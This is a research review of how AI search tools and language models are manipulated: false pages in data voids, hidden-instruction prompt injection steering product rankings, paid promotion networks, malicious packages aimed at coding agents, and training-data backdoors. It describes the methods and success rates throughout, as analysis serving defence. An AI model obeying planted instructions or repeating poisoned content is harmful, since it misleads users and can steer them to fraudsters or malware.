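An AI search tool can give a false answer by repeating a false claim it finds on a web page. In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs and said he had won a championship that did not exist. Germain reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that ChatGPT and Google then repeated the claim to anyone who asked. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took him 20 minutes to write, and within a day ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results were presenting the claim as fact. Claude did not repeat it.

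The tools almost certainly found the article by searching, even though Schneier on Security discusses the test under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). A day is far too short for companies to retrain and release several products.

### How an AI search answer is made

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI search tool as an ordinary search engine with language models before and after it. One model turns the user's question into simpler searches. The search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and other models summarise the pages and write an answer with links to its sources. Products differ in details such as whether they pass the model whole pages or only short extracts.

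| Step | What the tool does | What an outsider can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Turns the question into one or more searches | The words people use, for instance by spreading a new term |
| Search | Gets a ranked list of pages | Whether the search engine knows the page, and how high it ranks |
| Selection | Keeps a few pages, sometimes after reordering them | How relevant the page looks |
| Reading | Gives the model the text, an extract or a summary | What the page says |
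| Writing | Composes one answer | How the page's claims compare with other pages and with what the model already knows |
| Citation | Links parts of the answer to pages | Whether the page looks like a source worth citing |

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four outcomes for a page. An AI search tool can cite the page (use its content and link to it), use its content without a link, list the link without using the content, or leave the page out. Content used without a link is the hardest for readers to check.

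The wording of a page matters only if the search finds it:

P(cited) = P(retrieved) × P(cited | retrieved)

The last term is the probability that the tool cites the page once it has retrieved it. Suppose a tool retrieves a page for 20% of relevant questions and cites it in 30% of those cases. The page then appears in 6% of answers. If a rewrite raises the 30% to 40% but lowers the 20% to 14%, the page appears in only 5.6%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that experiments with a fixed set of pages measure only the probability of citation after retrieval.

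People who use an ordinary search engine see several competing sources and can judge each one. *GEO-Flag* (2026) argues that a single combined answer makes this context less visible and may make users less willing to check the sources.

### Optimisation, deception and hidden instructions

Much of the effort to appear in AI answers is legitimate. Businesses have long adjusted their pages to rank higher in search engines, and Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term "generative engine optimisation" (GEO) for doing the same with AI search. Ordinary optimisation makes true information clearer or easier to find. Deceptive content makes false claims in ordinary prose, such as reviews of a product that doesn't exist. Hidden instructions, a form of indirect prompt injection, tell the model what to recommend, often in text that human visitors can't see.

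*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) considers optimisation harmful when it fabricates authority, adds misleading numbers, hides instructions or tries to steer models away from competing evidence. A page's owner can add misleading numbers unintentionally, because one common technique asks a language model to add statistics to a page and allows it to use hypothetical ones. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this technique to 80 product descriptions, and an automated checker flagged all 80 for numbers that the products' specifications did not support.

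Plain false claims can work better than hidden instructions. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) gave two Claude models several pages, one of them altered to promote a business, and asked for ranked recommendations. The business ranked first in 62 of 124 trials, and statements generally worked better than commands. The trials covered only eight combinations of question and model. The models received the altered page directly, so the experiment does not show whether a live search would have returned it.

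A filter that looks only for commands would miss such statements. *GEO-Bench* (2026) similarly reports that different filters catch different kinds of manipulation and that several strong rewrites keep most of their effect after filtering.

### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

Aggarwal and colleagues tested nine ways of rewriting web pages on 1,000 questions, which GPT-3.5 answered using the top five Google results for each. They rewrote one page at a time and measured its visibility mainly by its share of the words in the answer, giving early sentences more weight. Adding quotations worked best, raising the average score by 41%, from 19.3 to 27.2. Stuffing a page with search keywords, an old trick for ordinary search engines, lowered the score. In a test on Perplexity, a commercial AI search tool, adding quotations raised the same score by about a fifth.

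Some of these gains took visibility away from other pages. When the team added citations to all five pages at once, the fifth-ranked page's visibility rose by 115%, while the top-ranked page's fell by 30%.

Two studies in 2024 tested hidden instructions. In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) collected pages for eight products in each of 50 categories and tried to promote one that ranked poorly. With Perplexity's online model, the promoted product rose almost three places on average. The researchers gave the model links to the altered pages, so it fetched them from the web but didn't have to find them.

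For *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr published 50 web pages about fictional products and asked Bing's AI search for recommendations. Hidden instructions made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a fictional camera as a comparable one. When the fictional cameras competed with real brands, Bing recommended them 34% of the time without an attack and 59% of the time with one, about as often as the real cameras (58%).

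The pages would have ranked too low to appear in an ordinary search, so in most tests the team told Bing to search the website that held them. Some tests with more general questions also succeeded. Microsoft acknowledged the problem in 2024 and began adding protections. All the models in these early studies are now obsolete.

### Why gains can shrink or vanish

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found much smaller effects from ordinary optimisation. They tested nine methods on more than 1,900 questions in six areas, including shopping and news, and measured how many places a page moved up in the order of citations. Only 3 of the 54 combinations of method and area gave a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

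The largest average gain was 0.36 places, for retail products. Putting the unaltered page first in the text the model read raised it by 2.77 places. The order in which a search engine returns pages may therefore matter much more than their style.

Puerto and colleagues think they found smaller effects than Aggarwal's team because they measured something different. A page can supply more words to an answer without moving up the list of citations. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score Aggarwal's team used gave more weight to early sentences and still rose by 41%. GPT-3.5 may also have been easier to influence than later models.

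Competition reduces the gains further. As Puerto and colleagues let more pages adopt the same method, the average benefit fell towards zero. This is bound to happen in a full ranking, where one page can move up only if another moves down, so the average change across all pages is zero.

Nestaas and colleagues found that each seller gained by using hidden instructions, whatever the others did, but that all sellers received fewer recommendations once these attacks became common. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several attacks. The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models the situation as a repeated game between two competitors. In such games, the prospect of retaliation can make it worthwhile not to attack.

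Rewriting can also make a page harder to find. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) simulates the process from search to citation, using 171,003 documents and 2,700 questions. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, rewriting only the main text of a page reduced its presence in the top 20 search results by about 9% and in the top ten after the results were reordered by 16%. Citations in the final answers fell by 6%. The simulation uses a standard keyword-based search method, and commercial search engines may respond differently.

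### A 2026 test with live pages

Kong and colleagues tested current tools on pages they published on the web. They invented 80 brands and made six versions of a product page for each, one original and five rewritten by different methods. The six products had the same specifications, though prices in some runs varied by up to 0.2%. The team then asked ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini and Grok to rank them.

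If the rankings were random, each version would come first about 17% of the time. With the small price differences, versions produced by CORE, a method that repeatedly revises text in response to a model's rankings, came first 66% to 76% of the time, depending on the tool. Versions from each of the other four methods came first no more than 11.3% of the time.

CORE's lead depended heavily on the order in which the tools received the links. The table shows how often its version came first when all the prices were equal.

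| Tool | Random order | Original first, CORE last | CORE first, original last |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 82.5% | 73.8% | 93.8% |
| Grok | 65.0% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 82.5% | 23.8% | 28.8% |

With Gemini, CORE won less than 30% of the time in both fixed orders, and another method did better in one of them. The headline figures therefore overstate CORE's reliability. The team also used ChatGPT's rankings of these same products in the last stage of tuning CORE, which gave it an advantage the other methods lacked.

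Text tuned for one model can also rank worse with another. Kong and colleagues gave the same descriptions to Claude Sonnet 5.5 without web access, and it ranked the CORE version lowest on average. It ranked the unaltered original first 45% of the time, more often than any other version.

The researchers gave the tools links to the product pages or to a page that listed them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tools would have found those pages themselves. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), which compares Google Search, Gemini and AI Overviews, reports that AI search tools draw on different sources and can answer similar questions inconsistently. A page that influences one tool may therefore never appear among another's sources.

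### Data voids

An attacker faces much less competition in a data void, because the search engine has few other pages to return and the model's training data probably contained nothing that contradicts the attacker's page. Germain's ranking is an example, since few people, if any, had compared technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat.

Guerra and colleagues draw on work by Golebiewski and boyd, who studied data voids in ordinary search engines. A void can form just after a news event, before reliable reports appear. It can also form around a term that is new or has fallen out of use, or around an unusual phrase for a familiar subject. Some conspiracy theories create voids because no reliable publisher has answered them.

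Guerra and colleagues made up 56 harmless claims on subjects like these and published a web page for each. One claim was that small aircraft at an air show were always red. They asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro short questions about the claims in a neutral, excited or sceptical tone. They did not supply links, so the tools had to find the pages by searching the live web.

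The planted page appeared in 31% of answers. The tools cited it in 28.6%, used it without a link in 1.0% and only listed it in 1.4%.

Much depended on whether search engines could easily find the page. The researchers put 15 of the 56 pages on new websites and did nothing to bring them to search engines' attention. The success rate for the other 41 was 42.3%. If the tools received the same number of questions about each claim, those 41 pages account for the whole result:

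0.423 × 41/56 ≈ 0.31

The 15 hard-to-find pages must therefore have appeared almost never. Even in a data void, publishing a page isn't enough.

The tools cited or used a planted page in 29.6% of answers and added a warning in 26.8% of those cases. About 22% of all answers therefore passed on the planted content without a warning. Sceptical questions lowered the success rate slightly. The researchers could rule out a large effect from the tone of the question or the choice of model, but not a small one.

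Every question included the made-up term or claim, as if the user had already heard it. In a real attack, someone would first have to spread the term or claim, and the study did not measure how many people would then ask an AI tool about it. The study also did not test broader questions. A page about an invented children's supplement might appear when a parent asks about that supplement by name, but not when the parent asks which supplements are safe for children.

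People can fill a data void with accurate information. By 25 February 2026, a reader of Schneier on Security had asked Grok about Germain's title. Grok named him as champion but explained that he had published a fake article to test AI tools. By then, his test had been widely covered in the news. A false claim about a small company or an obscure medicine might never get that much attention.

Ordinary search engines have data voids too. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found that only 0.3% of the voids it identified carried one of Google's low-quality warnings. AI-written pages may now be filling some of these voids. This concern led to *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), which audited the pages that four AI search tools cite. Guerra and colleagues also mention research that identifies data voids as the reason chatbots refer to Kremlin-linked websites, although other researchers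 dispute that explanation.

### Fake brands in unfamiliar markets

A model's own knowledge seems to partly protect it. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) saved ten search results for each of 225 products in 15 categories. They replaced the most prominent real brand in some of the pages with a fake one, then asked 12 models for recommendations. The main tests were in Chinese, and a smaller set in English had similar results.

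When Luo and Chen altered the top three pages, the models recommended the fake brand in 13% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. In 275 tests with unaltered pages, no model named it.

The rate averaged 82% for restaurants but only 23% for phones and computers. Luo and Chen attribute the difference to the information models already have, which covers the main phone makers much better than local restaurants. An unknown phone brand has to compete with that information. Answers about a subject with plenty of web pages can therefore still be easy to influence if the model relies entirely on those pages.

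A single altered page had much less effect unless it came first. In that position, it led the two most susceptible models to recommend the fake brand in 27% of cases. In lower positions, the rate across six open models was 1% to 4%. This fits Puerto and colleagues' finding that position matters more than style.

More capable models were sometimes more vulnerable. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the fake brand in 40% of cases, against 13% for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Luo and Chen also tested two small models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and reasoning raised the rate by 18 percentage points in one and 9 in the other. When models recommended a fake brand, they often supported the recommendation with community discussions that the pages did not mention.

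Because the researchers altered saved copies, the experiment assumes that an attacker can get pages into the top results. Taking the top three places could be difficult, but an attacker would not necessarily need to break into a website, since 52% of the first-place results were on sites where anyone with an account can post, such as forums and blogging platforms.

### Paid promotion in China

Companies already sell this kind of influence. In March 2026, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a service that got major AI assistants to recommend a fictitious product. Luo and Chen say this took hours, but *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took days.

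Tang and colleagues investigated a network that publishes paid articles on three Chinese content platforms. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial vendor, then used the accounts that posted them to find others with similar posting patterns, such as several accounts promoting the same little-known brand within a day. They identified 3,755 accounts and examined 1,985 of them, which had published 466,357 apparently promotional articles. Except for the two articles they ordered, they relied on signs such as the wording of titles to infer that an article was paid promotion.

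Most articles about smaller clients promoted ordinary products, but some of these clients sold health products or financial services, where bad advice can do serious harm. Many articles ranked the products in a category and put the client's at the top, so they looked like answers to a shopper's question.

The researchers then put such questions to nine Chinese and American assistants. All nine cited articles from the network, which is strong evidence that they retrieved the articles live. Of the cited pages the researchers could retrieve, 4.5% came from accounts they had identified. The share was 20% under the loosest definition, which counted any page that named the client and so could include genuine coverage. Both figures apply only to questions the network was trying to answer, and the share across all AI searches is probably much smaller.

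In a partly separate set of questions, eight of the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for leading brands in the same categories. Tang and colleagues say they have shown that the placements are effective, but acknowledge that this comparison shows only an association. The assistants might have named some of the clients without the placements.

Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, provides better evidence of influence. When the team asked it to rank road-bike brands, it described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" in two of three runs, with one of the network's clients as king. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. On one platform alone, 107 accounts had used the phrase. Wenxin is unlikely to have produced such distinctive wording by coincidence.

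Tang and colleagues also found accounts that mostly advertised fake after-sales hotlines. Fake hotline numbers are worrying because an assistant needs to copy only one line to put a customer in touch with a fraudster. The researchers treated these accounts as a separate operation and did not test whether assistants repeated the numbers.

### Phishing pages and malicious code

In one case from Netcraft's 2025 work on login questions, Perplexity gave a fake bank login page as its first link. The page was online at the time and Perplexity searches the web, so live retrieval is by far the most likely explanation. But the fraudster may have written the page for ordinary search engines or for victims of phishing emails, without thinking about AI. Netcraft's larger test in June 2026 is a better guide to how often this happens than a single case.

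Netcraft also described a fake programming interface for the cryptocurrency network Solana. The interface sent users' payments to the attacker, who promoted it with tutorials, forum answers and code repositories that made it look widely used. Netcraft found at least five people who had copied the malicious code into public projects, some of which showed signs that AI coding tools had been used. This suggests that an assistant may have passed on the code, but a programmer could also have copied it from a tutorial. It is also an assumption that an assistant would have retrieved the code from the live web.

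The same uncertainty applies to PromptMink, a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs has tracked since 2025. According to an article on longform.social, the attackers wrote persuasive descriptions for malicious software packages to make AI coding agents more likely to find and choose them. The article attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group that steals from people who work with cryptocurrency. Unlike slopsquatting, this approach doesn't depend on a model inventing the package's name.

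VPN Central's *Claude-assisted commit adds PromptMink malware to crypto trading agent* describes one apparent success. A code change that listed Claude as co-author added a package to a cryptocurrency trading program, and that package later brought in malicious code. The co-author credit shows that Claude helped make the change, but not how the package was chosen. Claude may have found the package's description in a search, or the developer may have asked for the package by name. A record of Claude's searches and the developer's request could show which happened.

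## How these attacks differ from poisoning and prompt injection

People often use "poisoning" for two different problems. A chatbot can repeat a false claim because its search tool found the claim on a web page, or because the model learned it in training. Deleting the page fixes the first problem but not the second, which may require more training.

The table compares the attacks that rely on observing outputs (the first three rows) with four others. In training-data poisoning, an attacker inserts material into the data a model learns from. A private retrieval collection is a set of documents that an organisation lets its assistant search, such as internal manuals. Model extraction means using a model's answers to many queries to copy it or recover parts of it. Membership inference means working out from a model's answers whether its training data included a particular record, such as one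 patient's file.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | When | What the attacker must know | How long it lasts | Who can detect it | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords | Nothing in the AI system | After the model's release | Which passwords the model favours | Until the user changes the password | Anyone who samples the model | A new, properly random password |
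| Claiming an invented name | A package, domain or similar resource | Before the victim uses the name | Which names the model invents | While the resource stays up | Platform operators, providers, researchers | Removing the resource and blocking the name |
| Writing pages for AI search | A page that the search finds | Before the question | What people ask | While the search returns the page | Search companies, careful readers | Removing or demoting the page |
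| Training-data poisoning | Part of the training data | Before or during training | What developers are likely to collect | Potentially for the model's lifetime | Mainly the developer, with difficulty | Filtering the data, further training or retraining |
| Poisoning a private collection | A document in the collection | Before the question | What the assistant's users ask | Until someone deletes the document | The collection's owner | Deleting the document and updating the search index |
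| Indirect prompt injection | Content that the model reads | Before or during the task | Roughly what the model can do | Often one task, longer if the agent saves the text | The provider or the agent's owner, from logs | Removing the content and limiting the agent's powers |
| Model extraction or membership inference | Nothing beyond access to answers | After the model's release | For membership inference, the record in question | Permanently, once the attacker knows the secret | The provider, from unusual queries | Limits on queries, which can't undo a leak |

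An attacker who can observe a model's outputs gets feedback before acting. For example, they can check that the model produces an invented package name before registering it. Someone who plants text for a future model to train on, by contrast, has to guess what its developers will collect and keep, and may wait months to find out whether the attack worked.

Model extraction and membership inference also consist of asking questions and studying the answers, but their aim is to learn confidential information about the model or its data. A slopsquatter learns nothing confidential, because any customer could get the same invented name. The harm comes when somebody else acts on that name. Attacks that exploit predictable passwords are more like extraction and inference because the attacker does learn a secret, but it belongs to another user rather than to the provider.

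Poisoning a private collection resembles writing pages for AI search, since the model reads the attacker's text in both cases. But anyone can publish a web page, while a private collection includes only documents from sources its owner has connected, such as staff files or customers' emails. The term "RAG poisoning" obscures this difference. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved documents. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the think tank Demos uses "RAG poisoning" for placing false material on credible-looking public websites.

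### Would the attack work on a frozen model?

Training-data poisoning is the only attack in the table that would fail if the developer had frozen the model before the attacker began. Freezing a model stops its parameters from changing, but the model can still search the web, read documents and use tools.

Training-data poisoning does not work on a model that is already frozen, because the model learns nothing from new text. The other attacks can still work. The passwords a model generates most often and the names it invents come from training that has already happened. Germain's article about eating hot dogs reached chatbots through search, with no retraining, and a hidden instruction can work on a model that was never trained on it.

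The attacks that pass still differ in whether they change the model's answer. Slopsquatting and phantom domains do not, at least until a search tool or later training picks up the new registration. In attacks on AI search and private collections, and in prompt injection, the attacker's text helps to shape the answer. A provider that checks for tampering by comparing a model's answers before and after an attack could therefore detect a planted page but not a newly registered package.

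Outsiders can't always tell whether a hosted model has stayed the same. DeepSeek's public service doesn't let customers lock the version they use. Churilov requested the model under a name that was supposed to refer to V3.2, but replies from the same period carried the identifier of a V4 model. The model may have changed during the tests or shortly afterwards.

Unit 42 used similar reasoning when it argued that its two models came out too early to have learned the malicious domains from the fraudsters' sites. If so, an attacker could have found the names by asking the models.

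The models' release dates matter in only one of Unit 42's six cases. In the other five, the models named the domain before the fraudster registered it, so the registration could not have influenced the answer, whatever the models' age. In the sixth, which involved a bank in the United Arab Emirates, a fraudster already held the domain when the models named it. That registration came before the release of at least one of the models, so the release dates are weak evidence that it did not influence the answer. Even if all the models had been fixed before the registration, that would show only that the fraudster did not influence them, not that they influenced the fraudster.

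### What training-data poisoning requires

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after the trigger.

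The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

Although 250 documents is a small number, this attack needs access that a slopsquatter doesn't. Souly and colleagues inserted the documents themselves and assumed an attacker who could change training examples at will. A real attacker would have to get the documents past the developer's collection and filtering. However, the attacker doesn't need to observe any outputs and can prepare the documents before the model exists.

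The attacks also differ in how long their effects last. A backdoor stays in the model after the poisoned documents have disappeared from the web, and ordinary testing can miss it because the model behaves normally without the trigger. An attack that relies on a malicious package stops when npm removes the package, even if models keep suggesting the name for years.

A backdoor isn't necessarily permanent. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models receive after initial training.

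### When a planted page ends up in training data

A page written for AI search can keep its influence after someone deletes it if a developer has already copied it into a training collection. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text that outsiders add to web pages through public comments would end up in such a collection.

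The team looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's archive and found them on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments with their own text in copies of the pages, without posting anything on live sites. The software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of these comments. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training collection. The estimated chance that a comment aimed at a random page would reach the training data is therefore

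0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of the archive would be more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067%). That comparison assumes an attacker who tries every page in the archive. The estimate may also be too high, because some sites with visible comment sections block automated posts, and other developers may filter their data differently.

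Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data, the number that worked for Souly's team. But Souly's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only about a thirtieth as much poisoned text. It is unclear whether that would be enough, particularly for an attacker who wants to change a model's opinions rather than make it produce gibberish.

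The team also tested the effect on opinions by training models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. It then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The largest model did so 52.5% of the time with clean data and 71.5% of the time when poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

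Most of this effect disappeared after instruction tuning. The poisoned model's score fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for the clean one. The smallest model kept about 40% of the original effect, but the largest kept less than 15%. If that trend continues, much larger commercial models would keep little of the effect, though the experiment can't establish that.

A planted page can affect a model's answers when a search tool retrieves it or when the model is trained on it, and only retrieval works on a model whose weights are frozen. Investigators can get some idea of which is happening by asking the same question with web search turned off. If the false claim disappears, the tool was probably retrieving it. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training or may be inventing it independently.

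Invented package names can also enter training data. A model may learn one from documentation that another model wrote, then repeat it as though it were real. Some of the 23 names in Churilov's study that had once hosted malware may have entered training data in a similar way. In that case, an earlier attacker helped put the name into the model, perhaps by accident, but anyone trying to exploit it now would still need only to observe the output.

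### A squatted resource that carries instructions

The attack that Spira and colleagues tested has two steps. The first, claiming an invented name, depends on observing outputs. The second, indirect prompt injection, would work just as well if the agent had found the attacker's text another way.

Each step needs its own fix. If the agent gets the address right, it never sees the attacker's instructions. If it gets the address wrong, ignoring instructions in the downloaded files still leaves the user with a stranger's software, which they may run later.

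Spira and colleagues call their attack "promptware", meaning input designed to act like malware by steering a model. They distinguish it from slopsquatting, which they class as a software supply-chain attack, because promptware targets the running AI application, whereas slopsquatting targets the code the model produces. The distinction is useful for their tests with planted instructions. It is less clear in one of the skill tests, which was close to a programmer installing a malicious package because the agent ran harmful code from an ordinary-looking file while using the skill.

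### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that publish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024. The network published 3.6 million articles that year, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). It mostly republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Its human audience seems small. The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

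In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports. The project called this "LLM grooming".

Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard tested the idea the following month. It prompted ten chatbots with 15 false claims the network had spread, each worded in three ways. According to DW, one wording asked neutrally whether the claim was correct, another assumed that it was, and the third imitated someone trying to get the chatbot to write disinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of the 450 answers and presented the facts correctly in less than half.

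Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers cited a Pravda site to support a false claim.

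Several differences between the studies could explain the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard tested six chatbots that the later study left out, and a third of its questions were attempts to obtain false content. Alyukov and colleagues also say that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions or its scoring rules, and that it did not distinguish between repeating a claim and flagging it as disinformation. The later study came about six weeks after NewsGuard's widely reported audit, so some companies may have changed their products by then.

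Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids. All 34 citations appeared in answers to ten of their questions, five taken from NewsGuard and five about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. The other three questions concerned broad claims that reputable media had already debunked. Their 96 answers contained no Pravda citations, compared with about eight expected at the average rate. This supports the data-void explanation, but three questions are very few, and almost all the citations came from one chatbot, Copilot.

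Data voids also can't explain every result in the study. Seventeen of the 21 answers that supported a false claim did so without using a Pravda link. Gemini produced about two thirds of the 21, although Copilot, not Gemini, cited the network. Gemini may have used other websites, learned the claims in training or simply agreed with the question. If the network had influenced a model through training, the effect might appear in answers like these, but the study can't identify their cause.

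Data voids and grooming can also occur together, since a data void explains how a page reaches an answer, while grooming describes what the publisher intended. A publisher who wanted to influence chatbots would have the most success in data voids. Alyukov and colleagues reply that such a publisher would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas the Pravda network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, regardless of how well other media cover the subject. This is evidence against careful targeting, but a publisher could still flood the web and expect some articles to land in voids.

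The frozen-model test helps separate claims that commentators have mixed together. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", which a frozen model could also use. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes the same audit as evidence that the articles had entered training data. But a chatbot that links to a Pravda article most likely found it by searching. Neither audit separates the effects of search from those of training.

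The articles could still get into training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors had used the network's sites as sources. Developers commonly train models on Wikipedia. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the model's developers removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network's, from its training data. The removal shows that they took the risk seriously, but it does not show that the network had changed any model.

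The largest study so far suggests that the Pravda network now accounts for few of the hostile-state sources that AI assistants cite. In *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies of the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by a hostile state appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to these sources. Most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions.

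These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so a shortage of reliable pages can't easily explain them. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame how the assistants choose sources in each language. They also found no increase in hostile citations before the election, which they take as a sign that coordinated interference was not the main cause. But a network that publishes all year wouldn't necessarily produce a peak before an election.

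On this evidence, the Pravda network belongs with web pages that influence AI search. It is not a clear example of an attack based on observing outputs, because none of these studies reports that its operators monitored chatbots' answers and adjusted their articles in response.

### How the official catalogues classify these attacks

The March 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes attacks during training from attacks on a deployed model and lists the capabilities each one needs. "Query access" is the ability to ask the model questions, and "resource control" is the ability to change documents or web pages that the model reads while it is running. NIST classifies indirect prompt injection as an attack that uses resource control, and membership inference and model extraction as privacy attacks.

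Pages written for AI search fit NIST's idea of resource control well, but slopsquatting fits it less well. In slopsquatting, the attacker needs query access and controls a package, but if a programmer installs that package by hand, nothing the attacker wrote reaches the model.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has the closest match, with one entry on discovering hallucinations and another on publishing the entities named in them. It has separate entries for training-data poisoning, prompt injection and retrieval-data poisoning. An analyst can therefore record the attack by Spira and colleagues as a sequence of steps rather than under a single label.

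OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, puts invented packages under "Misinformation" in its 2025 list for language model applications. Its example is an attacker who finds package names that coding assistants often invent and publishes malicious packages under those names. Prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and weaknesses in retrieval systems have their own categories. Because the "Misinformation" label describes the model's mistake rather than the attacker's use of it, a company might leave the problem to the people who check answers for accuracy and not tell those who manage its software packages.

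Predictable passwords don't fit easily into any of these AI categories. They are closer to an older kind of software flaw, the use of insufficiently random values, which MITRE lists in its separate catalogue of software weaknesses.

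## What AI providers can do

A provider can solve the password problem by having the model call a secure generator. Invented names are harder to fix, because the model has to pick the right package or address for each request. A provider can train the model to invent fewer names, restrict the names it can write, or check each name before an agent uses it. Most published tests of these defences cover software packages and small open models, because researchers can retrain those models and control how they choose each token.

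### Retrieval and self-correction

Spracklen and colleagues tried three defences on two models from their 2024 study. DeepSeek Coder, with 6.7 billion parameters, was among the best at avoiding invented packages, and CodeLlama, with 7 billion, was among the worst.

For retrieval, the team took the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI and had a Llama 2 model write questions that each package could help answer. This produced about 65,000 short statements linking a package to a topic. Before the model answered a request, the software added the five most relevant statements to the prompt.

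For self-correction, the team asked the model whether the packages it had just named were valid. If the model answered no, it had to respond again without them, up to five times. For fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples, the team removed the invented names from the models' earlier answers and trained on the 560,000 valid responses that remained.

The table shows the share of recommended packages that did not exist.

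| Defence | DeepSeek Coder | CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-correction | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Self-correction works only if the model can detect which packages it has made up. DeepSeek Coder was fairly good at this, but CodeLlama tended to classify every package as valid, so asking it again changed almost nothing.

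Retrieval has been less reliable in later tests. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) compared seven defences on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. Retrieval lowered the share of invented package names in only 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language.

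Five of the seven defences change how the model picks tokens. The simplest, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely token. Others compare the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model, or with those from its own earlier layers, to favour tokens that reflect better factual knowledge. Greedy decoding gave the best average balance between avoiding invented packages and recommending useful ones. But the baseline used a temperature of 1, so a product that already runs at a low temperature would gain less.

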